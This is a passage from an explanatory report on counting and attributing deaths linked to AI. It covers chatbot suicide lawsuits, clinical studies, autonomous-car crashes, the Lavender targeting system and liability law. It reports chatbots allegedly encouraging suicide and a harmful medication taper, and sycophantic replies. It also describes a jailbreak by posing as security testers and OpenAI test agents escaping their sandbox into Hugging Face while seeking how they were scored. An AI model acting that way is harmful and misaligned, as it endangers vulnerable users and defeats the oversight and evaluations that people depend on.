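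It would still be far larger than the number of known cases. If one in ten of the 78,000 had mentioned their distress to ChatGPT, 7,800 people a year would leave such chat logs before dying by suicide, even if ChatGPT caused none of the deaths. The existence of these logs is therefore very weak evidence that ChatGPT had an effect, though their contents can be stronger evidence.

Case reports also can't reveal a modest effect in either direction. A change of 1% would be about 780 deaths a year (720 with the original inputs). If ChatGPT added 780 deaths, a few might lead to lawsuits, but these would be hard to distinguish from the thousands of coincidences. If it prevented 780, coroners would have no record of them. World statistics would not help much, since 780 deaths are about 0.1% of suicides worldwide.

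### What transcripts can show

Unlike a suicide rate, a chat log can show what the user and the chatbot wrote, in what order, and whether the user was already planning to die when the chatbot first mentioned death. Occasionally it shows a moment when a different reply might have changed what happened.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, started using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. Tuquero (2025), a PolitiFact article based on court records and parts of the logs supplied by his family, reports that ChatGPT gave him information about methods and offered to help write a suicide note. When Raine wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan in his room so that someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT advised him not to. This exchange is about as close as a transcript can come to evidence that a different reply would have prevented the death,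 because Raine himself described how he might be rescued. It doesn't prove that he would have been, since he had also told ChatGPT that he tried to get his mother to notice the marks from an earlier attempt and that she said nothing.

OpenAI denies responsibility. In its response to the suit, it pointed to risk factors that Raine had long before he used ChatGPT and said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to crisis resources and trusted people. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company also said Raine told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts since age 11, that people had ignored his cries for help, and that a higher dose of his medication had made him suicidal. OpenAI also argued that he broke its terms of use, but this argument concerns blame rather than the cause of his death.

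If OpenAI's account is accurate, Raine had a higher risk of suicide even without ChatGPT, which makes it less likely that his death depended on ChatGPT. It still could have, since a death can require both an existing illness and a new influence. The 100 referrals suggest that the published excerpts are one-sided, but they also mean that the conversations continued for months while ChatGPT was responding to signs of danger. The full logs are under seal, so outsiders can't compare the excerpts with the rest.

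Early in 2026, a San Francisco judge decided to coordinate Raine's case with others against OpenAI. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) puts the number at 12 and reports that the cases were on hold until a trial judge was assigned. Eight of these cases appear in the motion for coordination. Five of the eight concern deaths, of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). None of the coordinated cases appears to have reached trial by mid-November 2026.

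In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, his estate's lawyers make the but-for claim that neither death would have occurred without his "relationship" with ChatGPT. They also describe him as "more than ready to believe" what it told him, and he had a history of alcohol abuse. The lawyers' two claims are compatible if the deaths required both his state of mind and the chatbot.

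Adams's estate has a separate suit in state court, which is now part of the coordinated group. OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss the suit by Soelberg's estate as a duplicate. The judge refused in April 2026, and both suits continue. One reason was that whether ChatGPT caused the killing may be a different question from whether it caused the suicide.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died in 2024, had formed an intense attachment to a Character.AI chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. In the final exchange quoted in the complaint by his mother, Megan Garcia, he wrote that he would come home to the character, and the chatbot urged him to do so. The log does not show what he took "home" to mean. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) describes how a judge allowed the case to proceed in May 2025, treating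 the chatbot as a product and not as protected speech. Garcia and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court will decide what caused his death.

Plaintiffs in several suits filed in 2026 try to address the problem of prior illness. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026, and his parents sued OpenAI in October. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports the family's account that he had no history of mental health problems, that he began asking ChatGPT about Stoicism in January, and that over three months the conversations moved on to nihilism and suicide. The family says that 23 days before he died, he asked directly about ending his life. They also say that a police investigation found no other explanation in his health or home life and named the conversations as a contributing factor.

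If that is right, OpenAI can't easily blame an earlier illness. But the lack of a diagnosis is weaker evidence than it seems. When the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention examined suicides in 27 states in 2018, more than half of the people who died had no known mental health condition. The police also couldn't observe what Habib would have done without ChatGPT.

The suit over Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old from Colorado who died in November 2025, rests on the claim that ChatGPT directly encouraged his suicide. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges*, his mother's lawyers quote replies that describe the end of existence as peaceful and tell him he can go when he is ready. He had already told ChatGPT that he was sad and had discussed his mental health with it in detail. OpenAI called the death "very tragic" and said it was reviewing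 the filings.

The causal chain may be easiest to follow in the death of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle who had epilepsy. IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* reports her parents' claim that ChatGPT first recommended medical supervision, then drew up a plan to taper her off her medication over about 25 days. When she reported confusion and then a seizure, it allegedly encouraged her to continue. She died in February 2026, and the medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Tests found little of the drug in her blood.

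The blood test supports the claim that Wan had cut her dose, and suicide cases lack physical evidence of this kind. But some people with epilepsy die in this way while taking their medicine as prescribed, so the death might have happened anyway. Wan also wanted to stop the drug because she feared that it was affecting her speech in job interviews, so she might have stopped without ChatGPT. Her parents sued on 27 October 2026. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT should not replace medical care and that newer models are better at recognising emergencies.

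Other suits may end without any ruling on causation. Eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. A state can usually win a case about misleading claims without proving that the product caused any particular death, so a victory for the states would not show that ChatGPT raises the number of suicides.

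### Clinical evidence of harm and benefit

Heavy chatbot use can be a symptom of mental illness as well as a cause of it. Writing in Psychiatric Times, the forensic psychiatrist Joe Simpson expects this to be the companies' first defence and compares it to the long argument over cannabis and psychosis. Case reports can't settle whether the chatbot caused the illness. In one by Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, a 19-year-old diagnosed with psychosis went from a few hours of gaming and social media to spending most evenings alone with a chatbot, while his treatment brought little improvement. When doctors first assessed him, he already believed he was receiving coded messages in online media. The chatbot might have kept the delusions going, or he might have turned to it because he was still ill.

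In the largest clinical study so far, researchers in Denmark searched the electronic records of about 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots, including misspellings such as "ChatGBT". PsyPost reports that they found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read every note and identified 38 patients with potentially harmful consequences, most often worse delusions (11 patients). They also found 20 patients who had used chatbots for practical tasks that were more likely to help than to harm.

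The 38 cases are less than 0.1% of the patients, but this isn't a harm rate, because clinicians only wrote about chatbots when the subject came up and the study probably missed many cases. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the 38 would have become worse anyway. Its senior author, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, nevertheless argues in Aarhus University's *New research* that enough is now known to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. This seems sensible as advice, since the possible harm is severe and patients lose little by following it, but the data don't support it as an estimate of the effect. The 2026 literature review *The Parallel Consultation* concludes that the existing evidence can suggest mechanisms but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

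The Danish researchers had set out to look for notes *compatible* with harm, but that caution was lost when their study entered the OECD's automated incident monitor. According to the machine-written explanation in the entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), the use of chatbots "has directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides".

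Surveys can reach people who never see a psychiatrist. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a survey of 3,466 US adolescents in which 14.7% reported that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. That figure is high, even allowing for teenagers who misread a reply or deliberately provoked it. But it measures what teenagers remembered chatbots writing, not whether anyone came to harm. The same review cites a long-term study in which depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI, as one would expect if distress leads to heavy use.

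*Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* followed people over time and found no overall harm. It surveyed 19,099 US adults, and 3,109 of them again later. It analysed the answers as if they came from a randomised trial, using weights to make people who used AI several times a week comparable to the rest. On a depression scale from 0 to 27, the frequent users' scores changed by 0.18 points less than the others', with a 95% confidence interval from 0.94 less to 0.59 more.

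That makes a large average effect on depression unlikely, but it is weak evidence about suicide. Only 16% of the participants returned, and those who became very ill may have been the least likely to return. The study also counted any frequent use of AI, including for work. Finally, rare but severe harm would barely change the average. If one user in 10,000 became worse by 10 points, the average would rise by 0.001 points.

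Experimental evidence supports one part of the proposed mechanism. In a March 2026 study in *Science*, according to Business Standard, 11 AI models endorsed users' positions 49% more often than humans did. In the part of the study with 2,405 participants, sycophantic replies could make people more convinced that they were right and less willing to resolve a disagreement. The same could plausibly happen to someone with a delusion, but the study didn't test that.

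A randomised trial published in 2025 also found evidence of benefit. Researchers at Dartmouth College tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot they had built, with 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders. Among participants with depression, those who used Therabot saw their symptoms fall by about half on average in four weeks, clearly more than those on the waiting list. The trial had a stronger design than any of the studies of harm. However, staff monitored the conversations and Therabot was made for treatment, so the result may not apply to ChatGPT.

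People who talk to ordinary chatbots often report that it helps. Tech Policy Press cites a survey of more than 1,000 young Americans in which 13.1% had used generative AI for mental health advice, and most of those users rated the advice helpful. In a 2024 study of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, 30 credited it with ending their suicidal thoughts. These reports should be held to the same standard as the claims in the lawsuits when used as proof of causation, because the students can't know what would have happened without Replika, just as the Raines can't know what would have happened without ChatGPT.

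### How to measure the effect

A randomised trial with suicide as the outcome would be the cleanest test, but suicide is so rare that the trial would have to be enormous. At the world's average suicide rate, a one-year trial with the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect) would need about 260,000 people per group to detect a doubling of risk. It would need 4.7 million per group to detect a 20% increase and about 1.7 billion to detect a 1% increase. Ethics committees also could not allow researchers to assign people to a chatbot that they expected to encourage suicide.

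OpenAI could run a version of this trial by releasing a new safeguard first to a random half of its US users. Independent researchers could then link both groups to death records under strict privacy rules. If 18% of 850 million weekly users are in the US, as Mengesha and colleagues assumed, each half would have about 76 million people and roughly 10,700 suicides a year, enough to detect a difference of about 4%. Emergency department visits for self-harm are far more common than suicides, so counting them could allow researchers to detect smaller effects or get a result sooner. But the trial would compare two versions of ChatGPT, so it could not show how many people would die without ChatGPT.

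To test whether a chatbot caused harm, researchers need people who lost access to it for reasons unrelated to their health. Research on 988, the US suicide hotline launched in July 2022, shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline* reports an analysis in which suicide fell most in the states where use of the hotline had grown most. *The Impact of Suicide Hotlines on Health* instead compared states by how many calls they had failed to answer before the launch. It found no detectable fall in suicides, and its estimates were precise enough to rule out even modest short-term reductions. States where use of the hotline grew quickly may have differed in other ways, but the launch could not have affected how many calls went unanswered before it.

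Researchers could study chatbots in a similar way using two events. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in November 2025, so researchers could compare 17-year-old and 18-year-old users before and after that date. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model named in many of the lawsuits, from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. In each case, some people will have switched to another chatbot, which would make any effect look smaller than it was. Researchers would need the companies' account records to find out who switched, and death records to find out who died.

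## Dividing responsibility between system, operator and developer

Proving that an AI system caused a death doesn't settle who should answer for it, because people built the system and other people decided where to use it. A count of deaths "caused by AI" usually runs three questions together:

- What acted? In other words, which person or machine carried out the last step, such as steering the car or dropping the bomb?
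- What made the difference? These are the causes without which the harm would not have occurred.
- Who is answerable? This is the person or organisation that should explain, pay or face punishment.

If a man stabs his neighbour, all three questions have the same answer, but with AI systems the answers often differ. The best-documented example is a death in Arizona in 2018.

### The crash in Tempe

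On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Uber had added its own driving system to the car, a Volvo. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

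- 5.6 seconds before impact, the system detected Herzberg. It then classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each change wiped the record of her movement, so it never predicted her path correctly. Its design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.
- 1.2 seconds before impact, it registered an emergency. Stopping in time would have required harder braking than its design permitted, and it suppressed any response for one second.
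- 0.2 seconds before impact, it sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown.
- 0.02 seconds before impact, Vasquez turned the wheel. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Vasquez had been looking down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid it or reduce its force.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, but Uber's set-up switched it off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies thought the two systems were incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking on and 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. In the simulations, the car missed her 17 times and hit her at under 10 mph the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and the simulations assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might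 have done worse.

Uber's software was driving when the car hit Herzberg, but she would probably have lived if Vasquez had watched the road or if Uber had kept Volvo's automatic braking available.

Officials answered the question of who was responsible in several ways. The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the "probable cause". It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. But the agency states that it does not assign fault or blame. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney's Office (2019) found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The company had by then settled with Herzberg's family (Meyer, 2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her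 to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers have argued that when a machine learns, there may be nobody who is answerable for what it does. Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The Responsibility Gap*, gave the argument its name. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires that they can predict its behaviour.
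2. A machine that learns can change its behaviour during use, so neither its developer nor its operator can predict everything it will do.
3. Some of its actions are therefore outside anyone's control.
4. The machine can't be responsible either, because it is not a moral agent.
5. So nobody is responsible for those actions.

Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applies similar reasoning to an autonomous weapon that does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could choose the wrong targets. As the weapon becomes more autonomous, the commander's orders determine less of what it does. Punishing the weapon makes no sense if it can't suffer. Sparrow adds the premise that a war can be fought justly only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

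Matthias's first premise is the most doubtful step. People are often responsible for a risk they created even though they couldn't predict the exact result. A man who lets an aggressive dog loose in a playground is responsible if it bites a child, although he couldn't have known which child it would bite. Uber probably didn't foresee that its software would keep reclassifying a woman with a bicycle. But as the NTSB pointed out, the system was still in development and failures were to be expected, so the danger to the public depended on the backup measures, which Uber chose and can be held responsible for.

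A developer can also be answerable for a failure it does not understand. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) discuss an example in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively. OpenAI was unsure of the cause but suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had combined to produce the flattery. It could still have tested for flattery before releasing the update.

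This reply doesn't close the gap completely. A developer might take every reasonable precaution and still release a system that fails in a way nobody could have expected. Perhaps nobody deserves blame then, but the same is true when a well-maintained tyre bursts, and courts can still decide who pays compensation. Sparrow's case is harder. A commander who sends out an unreliable weapon may be reckless, but recklessness is usually a lesser charge than deliberately killing civilians. Someone would be answerable for the deaths, though for less than if a soldier had chosen the same targets.

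### Blaming the nearest human, and blaming the machine

Blaming the wrong party is a more common problem in practice than having nobody to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how people can blame a complex system's failure on a human who had little control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. Her examples include the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, after which much of the criticism fell on the pilots, who had suddenly had to take over from the autopilot.

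Vasquez partly fits this description. Prosecutors charged her but nobody at Uber. The NTSB called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a machine that nearly always works. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. The agency found that Uber had done too little to counter this complacency. Her lawyer argued that Uber should have put a second employee in the car, and that a crash was inevitable without one.

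However, she can still deserve some blame even if she was a moral crumple zone and took too much of it. Her job was to watch the road, and in roughly the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The authorities say she was streaming a television show. Her lawyers say the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a messaging program on her work phone.

The opposite mistake is to blame a machine for a person's decision. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Ezell and colleagues recount that xAI traced this to a change in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot. The change directed Grok to respond in a specific way on a political topic. Although the behavior looked like a malfunction, an incident database that recorded it as a failure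 of the AI would be misleading, because Grok was following an instruction.

These mistakes bias a comparison between AI and humans in opposite directions. If an analyst attributes Herzberg's death to Vasquez alone, it disappears from the AI total, and if an analyst treats every harmful instruction as a malfunction, the AI total grows. (Whether people blame machines more harshly than humans for the same harm is a separate matter.)

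### Degrees of responsibility

The but-for test gives only a yes or a no. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, two computer scientists, propose a number between 0 and 1 instead:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the cause. Anything that isn't a cause has a degree of 0.

The main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets 6 votes to 5, any one of the six could have changed the result alone, so *k* is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the winner gets all 11 votes, five other voters would have to switch, making the result 6 to 5, before any one voter's choice became decisive. So *k* is 5 and each voter has a degree of 1/6. In a 1001–0 victory, each voter's degree is 1/501.

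The definition also works in the case where the but-for test failed, that of the man whom a chatbot and an online forum both encouraged to kill himself. One change, removing the forum, would make the outcome depend on the chatbot, so the chatbot's degree of responsibility is 1/2, and so is the forum's.

These degrees can add up to more than 1, because they are not shares of a total. In the 6–5 election, six voters have a degree of 1 each, which adds up to 6. A follow-up, *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), stresses that the degrees don't behave like probabilities and gives the example of an election with two voters, one controlling 8 votes and the other 3. The first has a degree of 1 because his votes decide the result. The second has a degree of 1/2 because her votes would matter if, for example, the first voter split his 4–4.

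If either an attentive driver or Volvo's braking alone would have saved Herzberg in the Tempe crash, then Vasquez's inattention and Uber's decision to switch off the braking each have a degree of responsibility of 1. If ten safeguards had failed and any one of them would have been enough to save her, each failure would still have a degree of 1. So a company does not reduce its degree of responsibility by putting a human in the car as a backup. A cause's degree of responsibility falls below 1 only when changing that cause alone would not have prevented the harm, just as changing one vote would not have altered the result of the 11–0 election.

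Chockler and Halpern define *blame* separately, as the degree of responsibility someone should have expected, given what they knew or ought to have known before acting. In a firing squad of ten, only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman who fired them has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. A developer's blame would therefore depend on its safety testing. If it had good reason to think that the chance of a fatal fault was 1 in 10,000, its degree of blame would be about 1/10,000 even if someone died, but it would be about 1/10 if the developer should have known that the chance was 1 in 10.

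These definitions deliberately leave out the agent's intentions and the alternatives it had, so a high degree of responsibility isn't a moral verdict. For example, a murderer and an inattentive safety driver can both have a degree of 1.

### How a jury divided the fault

Courts have to consider conduct as well as causation, and in a civil case they may have to assign responsibility in percentages. On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove his Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while bending down to find a phone he had dropped. The car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing next to it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee admitted he was wrong to be distracted and settled separately, according to Fortune (2025).

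Benavides's estate and Angulo sued Tesla over Autopilot, its driver-assistance feature. In August 2025 a federal jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, as Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports. The plaintiffs had argued that the car lacked three features:

- a restriction on using Autopilot in places like the one where the crash happened;
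- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention;
- automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane.

This list comes from the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal. The Chamber, a business federation, argues that these features weren't standard in 2019 and that no car of that year could have prevented the crash. It also says McGee was steering with one hand and pressing the accelerator, which overrode the driver-assistance features.

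The two sides disagree partly about the benchmark. The plaintiffs compare McGee's car with a safer Tesla that the company could have built, while the Chamber compares it with other cars on sale at the time. Under Florida law, courts judge a design by the state of the art when the product was made. That rule is sensible for deciding whether a company behaved badly, but it makes findings of fault a poor measure of harm. The same crash in a 2026 model without those features could lead to a different verdict, although the victim would still have died.

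The jury's 33% is a judgment about the conduct of McGee and Tesla, not a measure of how much of the death Autopilot caused. Tesla's conduct consists of human decisions about design and warnings. *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) describes an appeal brief in which the plaintiffs say that McGee was misled about how safe Autopilot was.

Tesla has a third of the fault but would pay about 74% of the $329 million in compensation and punitive damages. Insurance Journal (2026) gives the compensation due from Tesla as $19.5 million to the estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, which together make up 33% of a total loss of about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, all of it against Tesla. The size of awards is therefore a poor measure of the harm done by AI, because it mostly reflects how angry juries were with companies.

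In its motion to the trial court, Tesla (2025) called McGee the "sole cause" of the injuries. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed, and Curley (2026) reported on 9 November, in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, that the company still blamed McGee's recklessness. The appeal court does not appear to have ruled by mid-November.

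### Targets that software recommends

In war, people may intend the killing while software influences whom they kill. The best-known example is Lavender, a system that the Israeli army reportedly used in Gaza from late 2023 to identify suspected militants. The main public account, Yuval Abraham's investigation *Lavender* (2024) in +972 Magazine, relies on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects, and officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. The army reportedly knew from a manual check that about 10% of the identifications were wrong.

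The Israeli army disputes this. It has described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and says its analysts must examine each target independently. Outsiders can't check either account against the system's records.

If the officers' account is right, it is clear that people approved and carried out the strikes, but much less clear how far the deaths depended on Lavender. Someone whom Lavender wrongly marked, and whom no analyst would otherwise have suspected, would probably not have become a target without it. But the army might well have bombed a different house that day without the system. The officers also said that commanders allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a single junior militant. If so, this human decision could have affected the number of deaths as much as any error in the software.

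The 20-second check could create a moral crumple zone, because an officer who approves dozens of names a day this way is formally in control but has little chance to catch an error. But the commanders who set the pace and accepted the error rate knew the risk, so there is no responsibility gap. The degree-of-responsibility formula gives a similar result, since the officer and the commander both have a degree of 1 if either the officer's refusal or a stricter rule from the commander would alone have prevented a strike.

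Systems like this also don't fit the usual picture of an AI incident as a malfunction. Hoffmann classifies targeting systems as "harm by design" because they can cause harm while working exactly as intended. A count of AI failures would include only the mistaken identifications, while a count of AI-linked deaths would include everyone killed in a strike on a target the system helped to find.

### Agents with and without a human plan

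AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, can do most of the work in an attack that a human planned. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state and estimated that the AI carried out 80–90% of the work, with humans stepping in at perhaps four to six important decision points in each operation. These are Anthropic's own figures, based on records that outsiders haven't seen.

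Even if the AI did 90% of the work, it did not necessarily bear 90% of the responsibility. The hackers chose the targets and deceived the model by posing as legitimate security testers, and using a more capable tool does not make them less guilty. Anthropic is separately answerable for whether its safeguards against foreseeable misuse were good enough. It is also unclear whether the campaign would have happened without Claude. State-backed hackers were breaking into organisations long before AI agents existed, so the AI may mainly have allowed them to attack more targets with fewer people.

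No human planned the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities when some of them broke out of the test and into Hugging Face's systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with OpenAI's cooperation and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source on 20 July.

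This case is closer to what Matthias had in mind than any of the others. Nobody at OpenAI chose the target, and the company took a week to work out what had happened. But the reply to Matthias applies here too, because a developer that sets capable agents hacking tasks can foresee that some might get out of the test, even if it can't foresee where they will go. OpenAI was both the developer and the operator, so it can't pass the blame to a customer.

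To tell the two kinds of case apart, investigators need to know what instructions the agents received and how they acted on them. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep activity logs and details of the tools an agent used, and make them available to investigators on request. Public incident databases usually lack this information. A company that knew only that an AI agent had broken into its network might not know whether a spy or a faulty test was responsible.

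### The same events under three rules

The table classifies the five cases under three possible rules for what counts as an AI harm. Each rule corresponds to one of the opening questions.

| Event | The system performed the act | It would not have happened without the system | A court or investigator assigned fault to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe crash (1 death) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Key Largo crash (1 death) | No | Yes, if the jury was right | Yes |
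| Strikes using Lavender (number of deaths unknown) | No | Yes, for some deaths | No |
| Espionage campaign (no known deaths) | Mostly | Unclear | No |
| Hugging Face breach (no known deaths) | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Events that count** | **3** | **3 to 5** | **1** |
| **Deaths that count** | **1** | **2, plus an unknown number in Gaza** | **1** |

Several of these entries are debatable. The table lists McGee as the one who acted in Key Largo because he was reportedly steering and accelerating. The jury's verdict supports the "yes" in the middle column only if the comparison is with a safer Autopilot. In a car without Autopilot, McGee might still have dropped his phone and crashed. In the Tempe case, the NTSB listed Uber's failings as contributing factors, so a looser rule about fault would add that death to the last column. For the Hugging Face breach, "no" means only that no court or regulator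 appears to have made such a finding so far.

Two analysts could each report one death from AI and be counting different deaths. An analyst who counts deaths in which the system performed the act would include Herzberg's, while one who counts deaths for which a court found the developer at fault would include Benavides's. Counting deaths that would not have happened without the system has the greatest effect on the total, because it could include deaths from a war. This is in principle the right rule for measuring how much harm AI adds to the world, but it is also the hardest to apply.

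People can lower the figure for AI by counting only findings of fault, or raise it by counting every death to which a system contributed. Either choice can be reasonable if they count harms caused by humans the same way. Nobody requires a court judgment before counting a road death as caused by a human driver, so it would be unfair to require one for a driverless car.

### What the EU's new liability rules change

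The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, will make it easier to hold developers liable. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims still have to show damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not negligence.

The directive makes several changes that matter for AI:

- Software, including AI systems, counts as a product. (There is an exception for free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity.)
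- A court assessing whether a product is defective has to consider the effect of its ability to go on learning after its release.
- A manufacturer can be liable for defects that arise after the sale while the product is still under its control, for example through a software update.
- Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence if the claim is plausible. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
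- If a case is so complex that proof is excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, a causal link or both, as long as the victim shows that they are likely.
- The damage can include medically recognised harm to mental health, which could matter in cases about chatbots.

The presumptions would help most when only the developer has the logs. They also make the responsibility gap matter less in practice, because a company can owe compensation for behaviour it didn't predict and may not deserve blame for.

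Unlike the Florida jury's verdict, the directive doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim when a third party, such as a careless driver, contributed to the harm. In a crash like the one in Key Largo, the manufacturer of a defective car could owe the victims their entire loss and would have to try to recover part of it from the driver. On the jury's figures, Tesla would have owed $129 million in compensation instead of about $43 million, but the directive does not provide for punitive damages.

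Only individuals can claim under the directive, so it would not have helped Hugging Face or the organisations that the hackers attacked. A judgment under it is also not a finding of fault. If European courts begin to hold AI developers liable more often after December 2026, that will not necessarily mean that AI systems are harming more people than before.

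## Choosing the human benchmark and the measure of exposure

After deciding which harms to count against an AI system, an analyst still needs a human figure to compare them with. Suppose a medical chatbot gives seriously wrong advice in 5% of cases. In the same cases, specialists do so 2% of the time and family doctors 6%, while people who get no advice make a serious mistake 15% of the time. The chatbot's error rate is then two and a half times that of specialists, slightly lower than that of family doctors and a third of that of people without advice. All three comparisons are correct, so anyone who wants the chatbot to look safe or dangerous can choose a benchmark that makes it look that way.

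### The reference class problem

Philosophers call a general version of this difficulty the *reference class problem*. Suppose Maria is 60, smokes, runs marathons and is about to have her gallbladder removed at a small rural hospital. Surgical patients, smokers, marathon runners and patients at that hospital have different rates of death from medical error, so an estimate of her risk depends on which class we use. Maria belongs to all of them, and nothing about her or the operation makes one the right choice. Narrowing the class doesn't solve the problem, because the class of people exactly like Maria has one member, and its death rate will be either 0% or 100%.

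Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the main theories of probability all have versions of this problem, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief. People often think it affects only frequentists, who define probability as how often something happens in a class of cases. Hájek's solution is to treat all probability as conditional. On this view, Maria has one probability of dying given that she smokes and another given that she is a patient at that hospital, but she has no unconditional probability of dying. He concedes that this doesn't tell anyone which condition to act on.

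*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem for someone who makes predictions about thousands of patients, though they can't solve it for an individual. This should help somewhat with comparisons between AI and humans, which usually concern many cases. But "the human error rate" still has no clear meaning unless the comparison specifies which humans, which cases, and how much time and help they had.

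### The question decides the benchmark

Although no fact about a case picks out a class, the purpose of a comparison often does.

If a hospital wants to know whether adopting an AI system will reduce harm, the benchmark should be the people who now do the work, including the tired and the incompetent ones. It also matters whom the system would replace. Suppose nine doctors in a department make serious errors in 2% of cases and the tenth in 22%, so that the average is 4%. An AI system with an error rate of 3% would reduce harm if it took an equal share of everyone's cases. It would increase harm if it took cases only from the nine careful doctors. (Drunk drivers raise the average for human driving in the same way.)

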